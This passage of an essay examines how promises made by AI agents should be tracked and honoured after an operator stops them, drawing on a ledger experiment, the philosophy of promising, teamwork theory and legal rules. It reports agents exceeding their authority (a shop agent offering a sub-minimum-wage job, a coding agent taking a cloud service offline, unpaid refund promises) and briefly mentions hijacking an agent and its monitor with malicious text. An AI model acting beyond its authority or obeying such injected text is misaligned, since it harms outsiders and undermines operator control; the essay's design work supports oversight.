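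The first two columns of figures are from runs without a policy on who may cancel a promise. The ledger almost eliminated the first error, carrying out a promise Alice had cancelled, in four of the five models. It made the second error, dropping a promise because someone without authority cancelled it, worse in all five. The agents recorded a colleague's "don't bother" as a release in 42% to 85% of runs, and then followed the record. Without the ledger, a model that lost track of Alice's own cancellation would probably sometimes lose track of the colleague's message too, and so book the room she still wanted.

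The ledger and policy worked best together because the policy specifies who may cancel a promise, and the ledger preserves the result until the condition holds. With both, GPT-6 Luna no longer recorded any false releases, and Qwen3.8-27B recorded them in 1% of runs. All five models scored higher with both than with the policy alone, though only GPT-6 Luna's improvement was clearly larger than chance could explain.

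In a separate test, Wei and colleagues gave the models a ledger that correctly listed open promises and their creditors but never recorded releases. Gemma then carried out released promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, presumably because the ledger still listed them as open. Adding a line naming who had released the promise reduced this to 32%.

All the agents in this study kept running, and Alice always answered when they asked her. After an agent stops, a colleague has to read the ledger and ask in its place. People are probably better than these models at remembering a cancellation, but they may be just as inclined to take a manager's word that a promise has been cancelled. Everyone in the scripted channel worked for the same company, which makes the operator's policy a natural authority there.

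### Cancelling the task and cancelling the promise

Wei and colleagues take the creditor's power of release from the philosophy of promising, citing David Owens' *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). Roughly, Owens holds that a promise gives the other person authority over part of what the promisor does, and that only that person can give it up. On a rival view, promises bind because people form expectations and make plans around them.

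The two views usually agree, but they can differ when the promiser warns promptly that it can't keep its promise. Suppose the group tells the speaker on Wednesday that it can't arrange her travel after all, before she has planned anything around the promise. On the second view, she has lost little and may have little to complain about. On Owens' view, she can still hold the group to its word, and the warning is only a request that she release the group from its promise.

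Cancelling a task doesn't necessarily settle every commitment it involved, though the principal may think it does. The agent was working on the workshop for the head of the group, and she can release it from that work whenever she likes. But the group also owes the speaker a confirmation by Friday. The head is on the debtor's side of that promise, so "stop working on the workshop" ends the agent's commitment to her but not the group's commitment to the speaker.

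The third part of Wei and colleagues' definition seems to offer a way round this, since the group could adopt a policy that lets its head release any promise the agent makes. That is reasonable among colleagues who all work under the policy, but applying it to the speaker would let a debtor excuse itself. Singh's definition rules this out because the context has to contain both debtor and creditor. The group's policy therefore has no authority over the speaker, although the rules of a conference that both had joined might.

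There is still a good case for letting the principal cancel. Somebody must be able to stop an agent at any time and for any reason. If stopping it required the consent of everyone it had promised something, the agent would become harder to stop with every promise it made, and one stubborn counterparty could keep a faulty agent running. The head of the group also never chose to make this promise, and the workshop may have lost its funding. Singh also treats commitments as revocable in general, because an agent that could never change course would be of little use.

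I think none of this conflicts with the speaker's claim, since she isn't owed the agent's continued operation. A person can confirm her travel by phone while the agent stays off. The group can even decide not to pay for the trip, perhaps for a good reason, but it would then be breaking a promise it hasn't been released from, and it may owe her an apology and the price of a ticket. Singh adds that debtors should not cancel commitments arbitrarily, because commitments would then lose their purpose.

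The agent can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the condition into the promise, as in "If the workshop goes ahead, we will confirm your travel by Friday." If the group calls off the workshop before Friday, the commitment expires and nobody has broken a promise. The speaker also knows from the start what her travel depends on.

### Promises by agents in real shops

Agents running real businesses have reportedly made several promises that they couldn't keep or had no authority to make. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On 1 April it told customers that it would deliver products in person. Staff pointed out that it couldn't, which makes this a capability failure in Tang and colleagues' sense. The customers were Anthropic employees, and the agent's email tool couldn't send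 real emails, so no outsider was waiting for a delivery.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also covers a second phase with newer models and a second agent as manager. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and the manager agent cancelled the plan and apologised. After an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent offered them $10 an hour to act as a security officer. It backed off when someone told it that it had no authority to hire and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.

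In both cases a knowledgeable person was watching the conversation and stepped in before anyone relied on the deal. Having the agent check the facts before making a promise was more useful. In the first phase the agent quoted overly optimistic delivery times. In the second, Anthropic instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering, and customers got longer but more realistic estimates.

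Unpaid refunds would be a clearer example of a broken promise. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that a vending-machine agent, run by Andon Labs in partnership with Anthropic, promised customers refunds and never issued them. But the article describes this as a simulation, so it isn't evidence that real customers lost money.

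Andon Labs has since let agents run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where they make promises to real suppliers and workers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account by Andon Labs that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. The agent also interviewed candidates for a barista job and made offers by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers its agents hire. These protections are sensible because a barista still needs to be paid if the agent that hired them stops.

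None of these accounts describes an outsider left waiting after an agent stopped. They show that agents make promises too readily, but not how often promises go unkept because an agent stopped.

### A ledger entry for the speaker

The ledger in Wei and colleagues' experiment records the creditor, the promise, its status, who caused the last change and a short note. A colleague taking over from a stopped agent needs a few more fields. On Wednesday evening, the speaker's entry might look like this:

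| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owed to | The speaker, with her email address and phone number |
| Owed by | The research group |
| Promise | Confirm her travel |
| Condition | None |
| Deadline | End of Friday |
| Evidence | The agent's sent email, with its date and exact wording |
| Status | Open |
| Who may release it | The speaker, or someone she names |
| Who will keep it | A named colleague, who checks the booking at noon on Thursday |
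| Note | The agent stopped on Wednesday at four and had not booked anything |

The agent should write this entry when it makes the promise, and store it somewhere the group can read without the agent. The colleague can then update the status according to who says what:

| What happens next | New status |
|---|---|
| The head of the group says "forget the travel" | Open, until the speaker agrees or the group tells her it is breaking the promise |
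| Another speaker says that she is driving | On hold, while the colleague asks her |
| She writes that she will book her own train | Released by the speaker |
| The colleague sends her a confirmed booking | Done |
| Friday ends without a confirmation | Violated |

Wei and colleagues' ledger has no status for the last row, so a broken promise would stay "open" indefinitely. A colleague reading the list the following week might not notice that the speaker had already missed her train.

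## Telling the people who were relying on the agent

The speaker misses her train only because nobody told her on Wednesday that the group hadn't booked it. She could have bought her own ticket that evening. Most people would say the group should have warned her. It is less obvious whether the group also owes a warning to the caterer or the 28 invited guests. That depends on where the duty to give notice comes from.

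### What teammates must tell each other

Suppose two drivers travel in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. Partway there, A realises that he doesn't know the route either. If each driver merely intends to do his own part, nothing stops A from giving up and speeding away. Even two considerate drivers can fail, because B may see A turn off, wrongly conclude that A has given up, and make other plans. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use this example to argue that a team needs more than matching intentions. Each member $x$ also needs a "weak goal" $p$ towards a partner $y$:

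$$\mathrm{WG}(x,y,p) = (\neg B_x\, p \land G_x \Diamond p) \lor (B_x\, p \land G_x \Diamond M_{xy}\, p) \lor (B_x \Box \neg p \land G_x \Diamond M_{xy} \Box \neg p)$$

Here $B_x$ means that $x$ believes something, $G_x$ means that $x$ has it as a goal, $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will eventually be true, and $\Box \neg p$ means that it never will be. $M_{xy}$ stands for mutual belief, where $x$ and $y$ both believe something, both believe that the other does, and so on. So $x$ either is still pursuing the goal, or thinks it is achieved or impossible and wants both to know that. The joint commitment ends as soon as one member privately concludes that the goal is achieved or impossible, but the weak goal lasts until the members mutually believe this. Once A knows that he is lost, he has to signal but no longer has to lead B home.

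The theory also explains why the speaker is right to wait. A member who only suspects that her partner has given up keeps going, because she can count on the partner to tell her. If partners could drop out without saying so, waiting would be foolish, and most joint projects would end the first time a member doubted her partner.

Users often cancel a task because the reason for it no longer applies, even though the task is still possible. The 1990 definition of a weak goal doesn't cover this case, but a later version in *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) does. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings) restates that version as requiring a member to also make it known when the goal has become irrelevant.

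This "must" is part of the definition of a team, not a moral argument, so it doesn't cover people outside the team. The speaker has agreed to give a talk and is plausibly a member, but the caterer, who is still thinking about a price, is not. An invitee who hasn't replied is more like another driver in ordinary traffic, which is Cohen and Levesque's example of coordination without teamwork.

The theory also offers little guidance on crashes, because the duty begins when a member believes there is no longer any reason to pursue the goal, and a crashed program can't believe anything. The group is the better candidate for team member, and its duty begins when somebody in it finds out. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the members can always reach agreement eventually. They mention in a footnote that the commitment could avoid this assumption by having an expiry date that both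 sides know about.

Jennings separates the commitment from the convention, which is the rule for reviewing a commitment and telling others when it changes. In one sample convention, for agents with limited capacity to communicate, an agent that drops a commitment always informs those whose own work can't succeed without it. It informs those who would merely have found it useful only if the channels aren't overloaded. The agent would therefore always tell the speaker, who can't give her talk if she can't get there, but might not tell a colleague who hoped to share her taxi.

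Jennings's minimum rule for joint commitments is that team members must tell each other if their commitment to the shared objective or to the present team changes. The requirement about the team fits a stopped agent well. Even if the workshop is going ahead as planned, the speaker needs to know that her only contact no longer answers email.

Jennings reports that a fuller set of such rules produced a high degree of coordination in a system for managing electricity transport, even when conditions changed unpredictably. The system's members were programs, so this is evidence that notices keep members coordinated, but little evidence about what people are owed.

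### What lawyers owe when they withdraw

Professional rules might seem a closer model, since a lawyer is also an agent who sometimes stops before the work is finished. Rule 1.16 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct requires a departing lawyer to take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client, such as giving reasonable notice, allowing time to find another lawyer and handing over papers. The lawyer must also follow any rule that requires notice to a court.

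In the workshop case, the client is the research group. The rule therefore supports a proper handover to the group, with the ledger and the sent emails, but it doesn't protect the caterer. This is deliberate, because a lawyer who looked after the other side's interests would serve the client poorly. The official comments allow for one partial exception. If a client is using the lawyer's work for a fraud, the lawyer may have to announce the withdrawal and disown a document, so that outsiders don't keep relying on it.

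### Expectations and the losses they cause

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes a principle of loss prevention that can create duties to strangers. Suppose someone has led another person, on purpose or through carelessness, to expect something of them, and has good reason to think that person will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen. Under this principle, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, even if they never promised anything.

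A warning or compensation can be such a step. The Pomona College course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) point out that only one of Scanlon's four principles, the one about promises, requires a person to do what the other expects. It applies when one person aims to assure another who wants the assurance, and both know this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks that breaking such a promise can wrong a person who loses nothing by it.

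Both principles cover the speaker. A warning on Wednesday satisfies the first, because she can still buy a ticket, but not the second. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, treats it as the common view that a timely warning doesn't discharge a promise, and lists a minority, including Neil MacCormick and Peter Singer, who think it does. Both sides would want the group to warn her, so it can call before settling the question. The warning should therefore not withdraw the promise unless the group has decided to break it. For example, the group could say "We have not booked your train yet" rather than "We can no longer arrange your travel", which would withdraw the promise.

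An agent could also promise less. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that a speaker can avoid the duty to perform by adding a qualification such as "but I may change my mind". If the workshop agent had written "I plan to confirm your travel by Friday, but my operator may stop me", it would hardly have made a promise. The group would probably still owe the recipient a warning, because it could foresee that she would wait anyway.

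### People who merely received a message

Someone who received a message from the agent is entitled to a notice only if a sensible recipient would spend time, money or effort because of the message, and the stop would make doing so a mistake. For example, an invitee who buys a train ticket to a workshop has made no mistake if the workshop takes place, even if the agent that invited them is switched off.

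US contract law draws a similar line when it enforces promises on which people have relied. According to a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints, a promisor is affected only by reliance "which he does or should foresee". For the workshop, the test gives these results:

| Who | The workshop goes ahead | The group calls it off |
|---|---|---|
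| Speaker waiting for her travel | Notice that nobody has booked it | Notice |
| Caterer considering the offer | Notice of a new contact | Notice, worded to withdraw the offer |
| 28 people with invitations | None, unless the agent owes them an answer | Notice to all |
| 12 people whose invitations never left | None | None |
| Readers of a published post | None | A new post in the same place |

People can also rely on an agent's work without receiving messages from it. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. The mail server's list of recipients is therefore a good place to start, but someone should also ask who was using whatever the agent was maintaining.

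### OpenAI's prepared notice

In the 2023 OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed that an agent should always prepare for its own shutdown. In their example, an agent scheduling a five-person business meeting is turned off after sending two invitations. It should already have set up a script that automatically tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. They note that the same fallback would help after a crash.

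They cautioned that fallback procedures become difficult to maintain as the agent's sequences of actions grow more complex, and that a graceful fallback may sometimes need a second agent. They left open when a second agent would work and where it might fail. They also asked whether users should approve an action only if it comes with a fallback procedure.

The agent can avoid part of this difficulty by preparing one notice per person instead of one script per situation. With five people to invite, there are 32 possible combinations of who has been invited so far, but the agent needs only five notices. It saves each notice in the same step as the message that makes it necessary, so a crash can't leave one without the other, and deletes the notice when it finishes that piece of work.

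A notice prepared in advance should say only what will be true whenever the agent stops, which is that this piece of work is unfinished and that a named person will be in touch by a certain time. It should not suggest whether the speaker should still travel, because that may depend on the venue, the funding and the caterer, which the agent could not predict when it wrote the notice. If the notice says "The meeting may not occur", someone may cancel a hotel room for a meeting that takes place.

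Some research from 2026 is relevant to parts of this idea. When operators told models to report a cancellation to the person they had made a promise to, the models often did so, but those agents were still running. Cordon's outbox could store a prepared notice, and a gate like SoundGate could release it. But the tests of both systems counted prevented actions, not how many outsiders learned of a stop in time.

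### Who sends it when the agent can't

Something outside the agent has to detect a crash. A small monitoring service can hold the prepared notices and check for a signal that the agent sends every five minutes. If the service alerts a colleague after three missed signals, the alert comes 10 to 15 minutes after the crash. The colleague then decides what to send. The service should send a notice by itself only if nobody has responded to the alert and the recipient is about to incur a cost.

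If the group no longer trusts the agent, perhaps because an outsider has hijacked it, a person should send the notices. The agent may have altered the prepared texts or the list of recipients. Using a second agent is also risky. Shavit and colleagues warn that a malicious text that takes over one AI system can also take over the system that monitors it, if both read the text. A second agent is much safer if it only fills names into a fixed template and never opens the first agent's inbox.

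Sometimes the agent still works but has lost its authority. Its mail account may be closed, and even if it isn't, a message from the agent would suggest that it still speaks for the group. The group should then send the notice from an address it controls. Recipients may mistake an unexpected email about a failed booking for a scam, so it helps to reply in the existing thread. It helps even more if the agent's first message named the person who would take over.

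The most reliable notice is one the agent sends in advance, so that nobody has to send anything when it stops. The agent could have written to the speaker, "If you don't have a ticket from us by noon on Thursday, please buy one for up to £120 and we will refund it." If noon passed without a ticket, she would know to buy one. The deadline works much like the expiry date in Levesque and colleagues' footnote. The group would have to approve the refund in advance, and she would have to remember the deadline.

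### One exception to a complete stop

A notice sent after someone presses Stop looks like the kind of late message that a good stop prevents, and it is one if the stopped run sends it.

The group can avoid this by letting the agent stop completely and allowing a separate sender to release one narrow class of message. Before the task begins, a person approves these limits:

- The notice goes only to someone the agent has already written to or made a promise to, and only once.
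- Its wording is fixed, apart from the recipient's name, the unfinished item and the contact person.
- It makes no offer or promise beyond the time of the next contact, and it has no links or attachments.
- The stopped agent can't edit it, trigger it or delay it.
- The operator can block it.

The stop screen should show what will happen: "The agent has stopped. One notice will go to the speaker at 17:15 unless you cancel it." The operator then knows about the message before it is sent. The operator should also have a second button that stops everything, including notices, for cases such as a hijacking, in which even a fixed message to a fixed address could do harm.

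### Wednesday from four o'clock

Whoever takes over can work through the notices in this order:

1. List everyone who is relying on the agent, from the ledger of promises, the mail server and any unanswered questions in the agent's inbox.
2. For each person, find the next moment at which silence will cost them something.
3. Contact the person with the earliest such moment first, by phone if it is only hours away.
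4. Say what is cancelled, what still stands, and whom to contact.
5. Record who has replied, and try another channel for anyone who hasn't.

J. R. Jackson proved in 1955 that when one person has several jobs to do in turn, doing them in order of deadline minimises the worst delay. If there isn't time to reach everyone, how much each person stands to lose matters more, and the order may have to change.

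Suppose the workshop is going ahead. The agent reaches its spending limit at 16:00, and a colleague opens the ledger at 16:20. Three people have something to lose before Thursday lunchtime:

| Who | What happens next | Loss if the news comes too late | First contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Her £48 fare rises to £112 at 18:00 on Wednesday | £64 | 16:25, by phone |
| Invitee who asked about step-free access | Free cancellation of her hotel room ends at 20:00 on Wednesday | £95 | 16:45, by phone |
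| Caterer | It has to accept or refuse another job by 10:00 on Thursday | About £200 in profit | 16:55, by email |

The colleague calls the caterer last, even though the caterer has the most to lose, because there is time for all three calls. The colleague also has to ring the venue at 16:35, between the first two calls, because its office closes at 17:00 and nobody else can answer the question about access. A deadline like this is easy to miss because nobody at the venue is waiting for anything.

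The speaker doesn't pick up at 16:25, so the colleague leaves a voicemail and sends a text:

> We have not booked your train for 14 May. The workshop is going ahead, and we will still arrange your travel. The £48 fare is available until 18:00 today. Please ring Dr Patel before 17:45 to say whether we should buy the ticket.

At 17:45 she still hasn't replied. The agent's emails show which train she wanted, but there is perhaps a 20% chance that she has since made other plans. Buying the ticket now would waste £48 if she has, an expected loss of $0.2 \times 48 = £9.60$. Waiting would cost an extra £64 if she still needs the ticket, an expected loss of $0.8 \times 64 = £51.20$. If someone with authority to spend the money agrees, the colleague should buy the ticket and then tell her.

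Of the other 27 people with invitations, one has asked about vegan food and can wait until next week. The remaining 26 need no notice. The group only needs to take over the agent's inbox so that somebody reads their replies. If the colleague had started with a careful email to all 28 and finished it at 18:05, the speaker's fare would already have gone up, and 26 people would have read about a problem that didn't affect them.

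If the group had called the workshop off, the colleague would still tell the speaker and the invitee with the hotel room first, then write to the other 27 the same evening. If 5% of those 27 buy a £60 ticket each day, each day of waiting costs them a total of $27 \times 0.05 \times 60 = £81$.

The replies matter because a sent notice may go unread. Levesque and colleagues' standard would require the group and the speaker each to know that the other knows. Jennings points out that this is unattainable when messages can get lost, since the last message might always be the one that went missing. A practical group therefore asks for a reply only from people about to lose money and accepts a delivered email for everyone else.

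### When to wait or say less

Many stopped agents resume within minutes. If nine in ten crashes end with a restart within ten minutes, a service that waits ten minutes before notifying people sends a tenth as many notices, and the delay does little damage as long as nobody is harmed in the meantime. If someone might be, it is better to send a shorter notice right away, such as "Please don't buy a ticket before five o'clock. We are checking your booking." The recipient can follow it without doing anything that is hard to reverse. When a delay would harm no one, another reason to wait is that people who have received three false alarms may ignore the fourth notice.

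**Too many notices.** Jennings warns against announcing every change in a commitment, because this overloads the communication channels and distracts people the change doesn't affect. In one planning system Jennings describes, agents told each other only about significant deviations, since reporting small ones could set off a chain reaction of replanning. In the workshop, each person should therefore get one message covering everything they are waiting for.

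The problem is worse for a company whose agents all stop at once. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a loan chatbot that normally fails 1% of the time and then fails completely, when the company has only enough staff to handle the usual failures. If such a company sends 10,000 customers a notice with a phone number, and 5% of them call for four minutes each, its staff face about 33 hours of calls. It should write first to the customers who stand to lose something within a day, and direct the rest to a status page until it can give them an answer.

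**Confidential plans.** A notice has to say what will happen, but seldom why. "The workshop will not take place on 14 May" tells invitees what they need to know without revealing that the group has lost its funding. Similarly, under the comments to Rule 1.16, a lawyer who is asked by a court why they want to withdraw should ordinarily need only refer to "professional considerations". If the cancellation itself has to stay secret for another day, the group can ask people not to book anything until they hear from it, but it shouldn't tell them that everything is fine.

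Delaying the notice is better when it would warn the wrong person. If the agent stopped because a supposed supplier had tricked it into approving a payment, the group should call its bank before writing to the supposed supplier.

**Admissions of liability.** A lawyer may worry that a notice will later be used as evidence against the group. Much of that risk depends on the wording. The notice can tell the speaker that her train hasn't been booked, which she would discover anyway, without adding that the agent was badly configured, which is an opinion about fault that she doesn't need. If there is a contract, the group should also avoid saying that it won't perform unless it has decided not to, because that statement may entitle the other side to end the contract and claim damages at once.

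Delaying a notice can increase what the group legally owes. Someone claiming for a broken contract generally can't recover losses they could reasonably have avoided, but they can't avoid a loss they don't know about. The speaker can still get the £48 fare if she hears before 18:00, but if she hears on Friday, the group may owe her the extra £64 as well as an apology. A lawyer can reasonably have until shortly before the next person incurs a cost to review a notice. If the review isn't finished by then, the group should send the bare facts and explain later.
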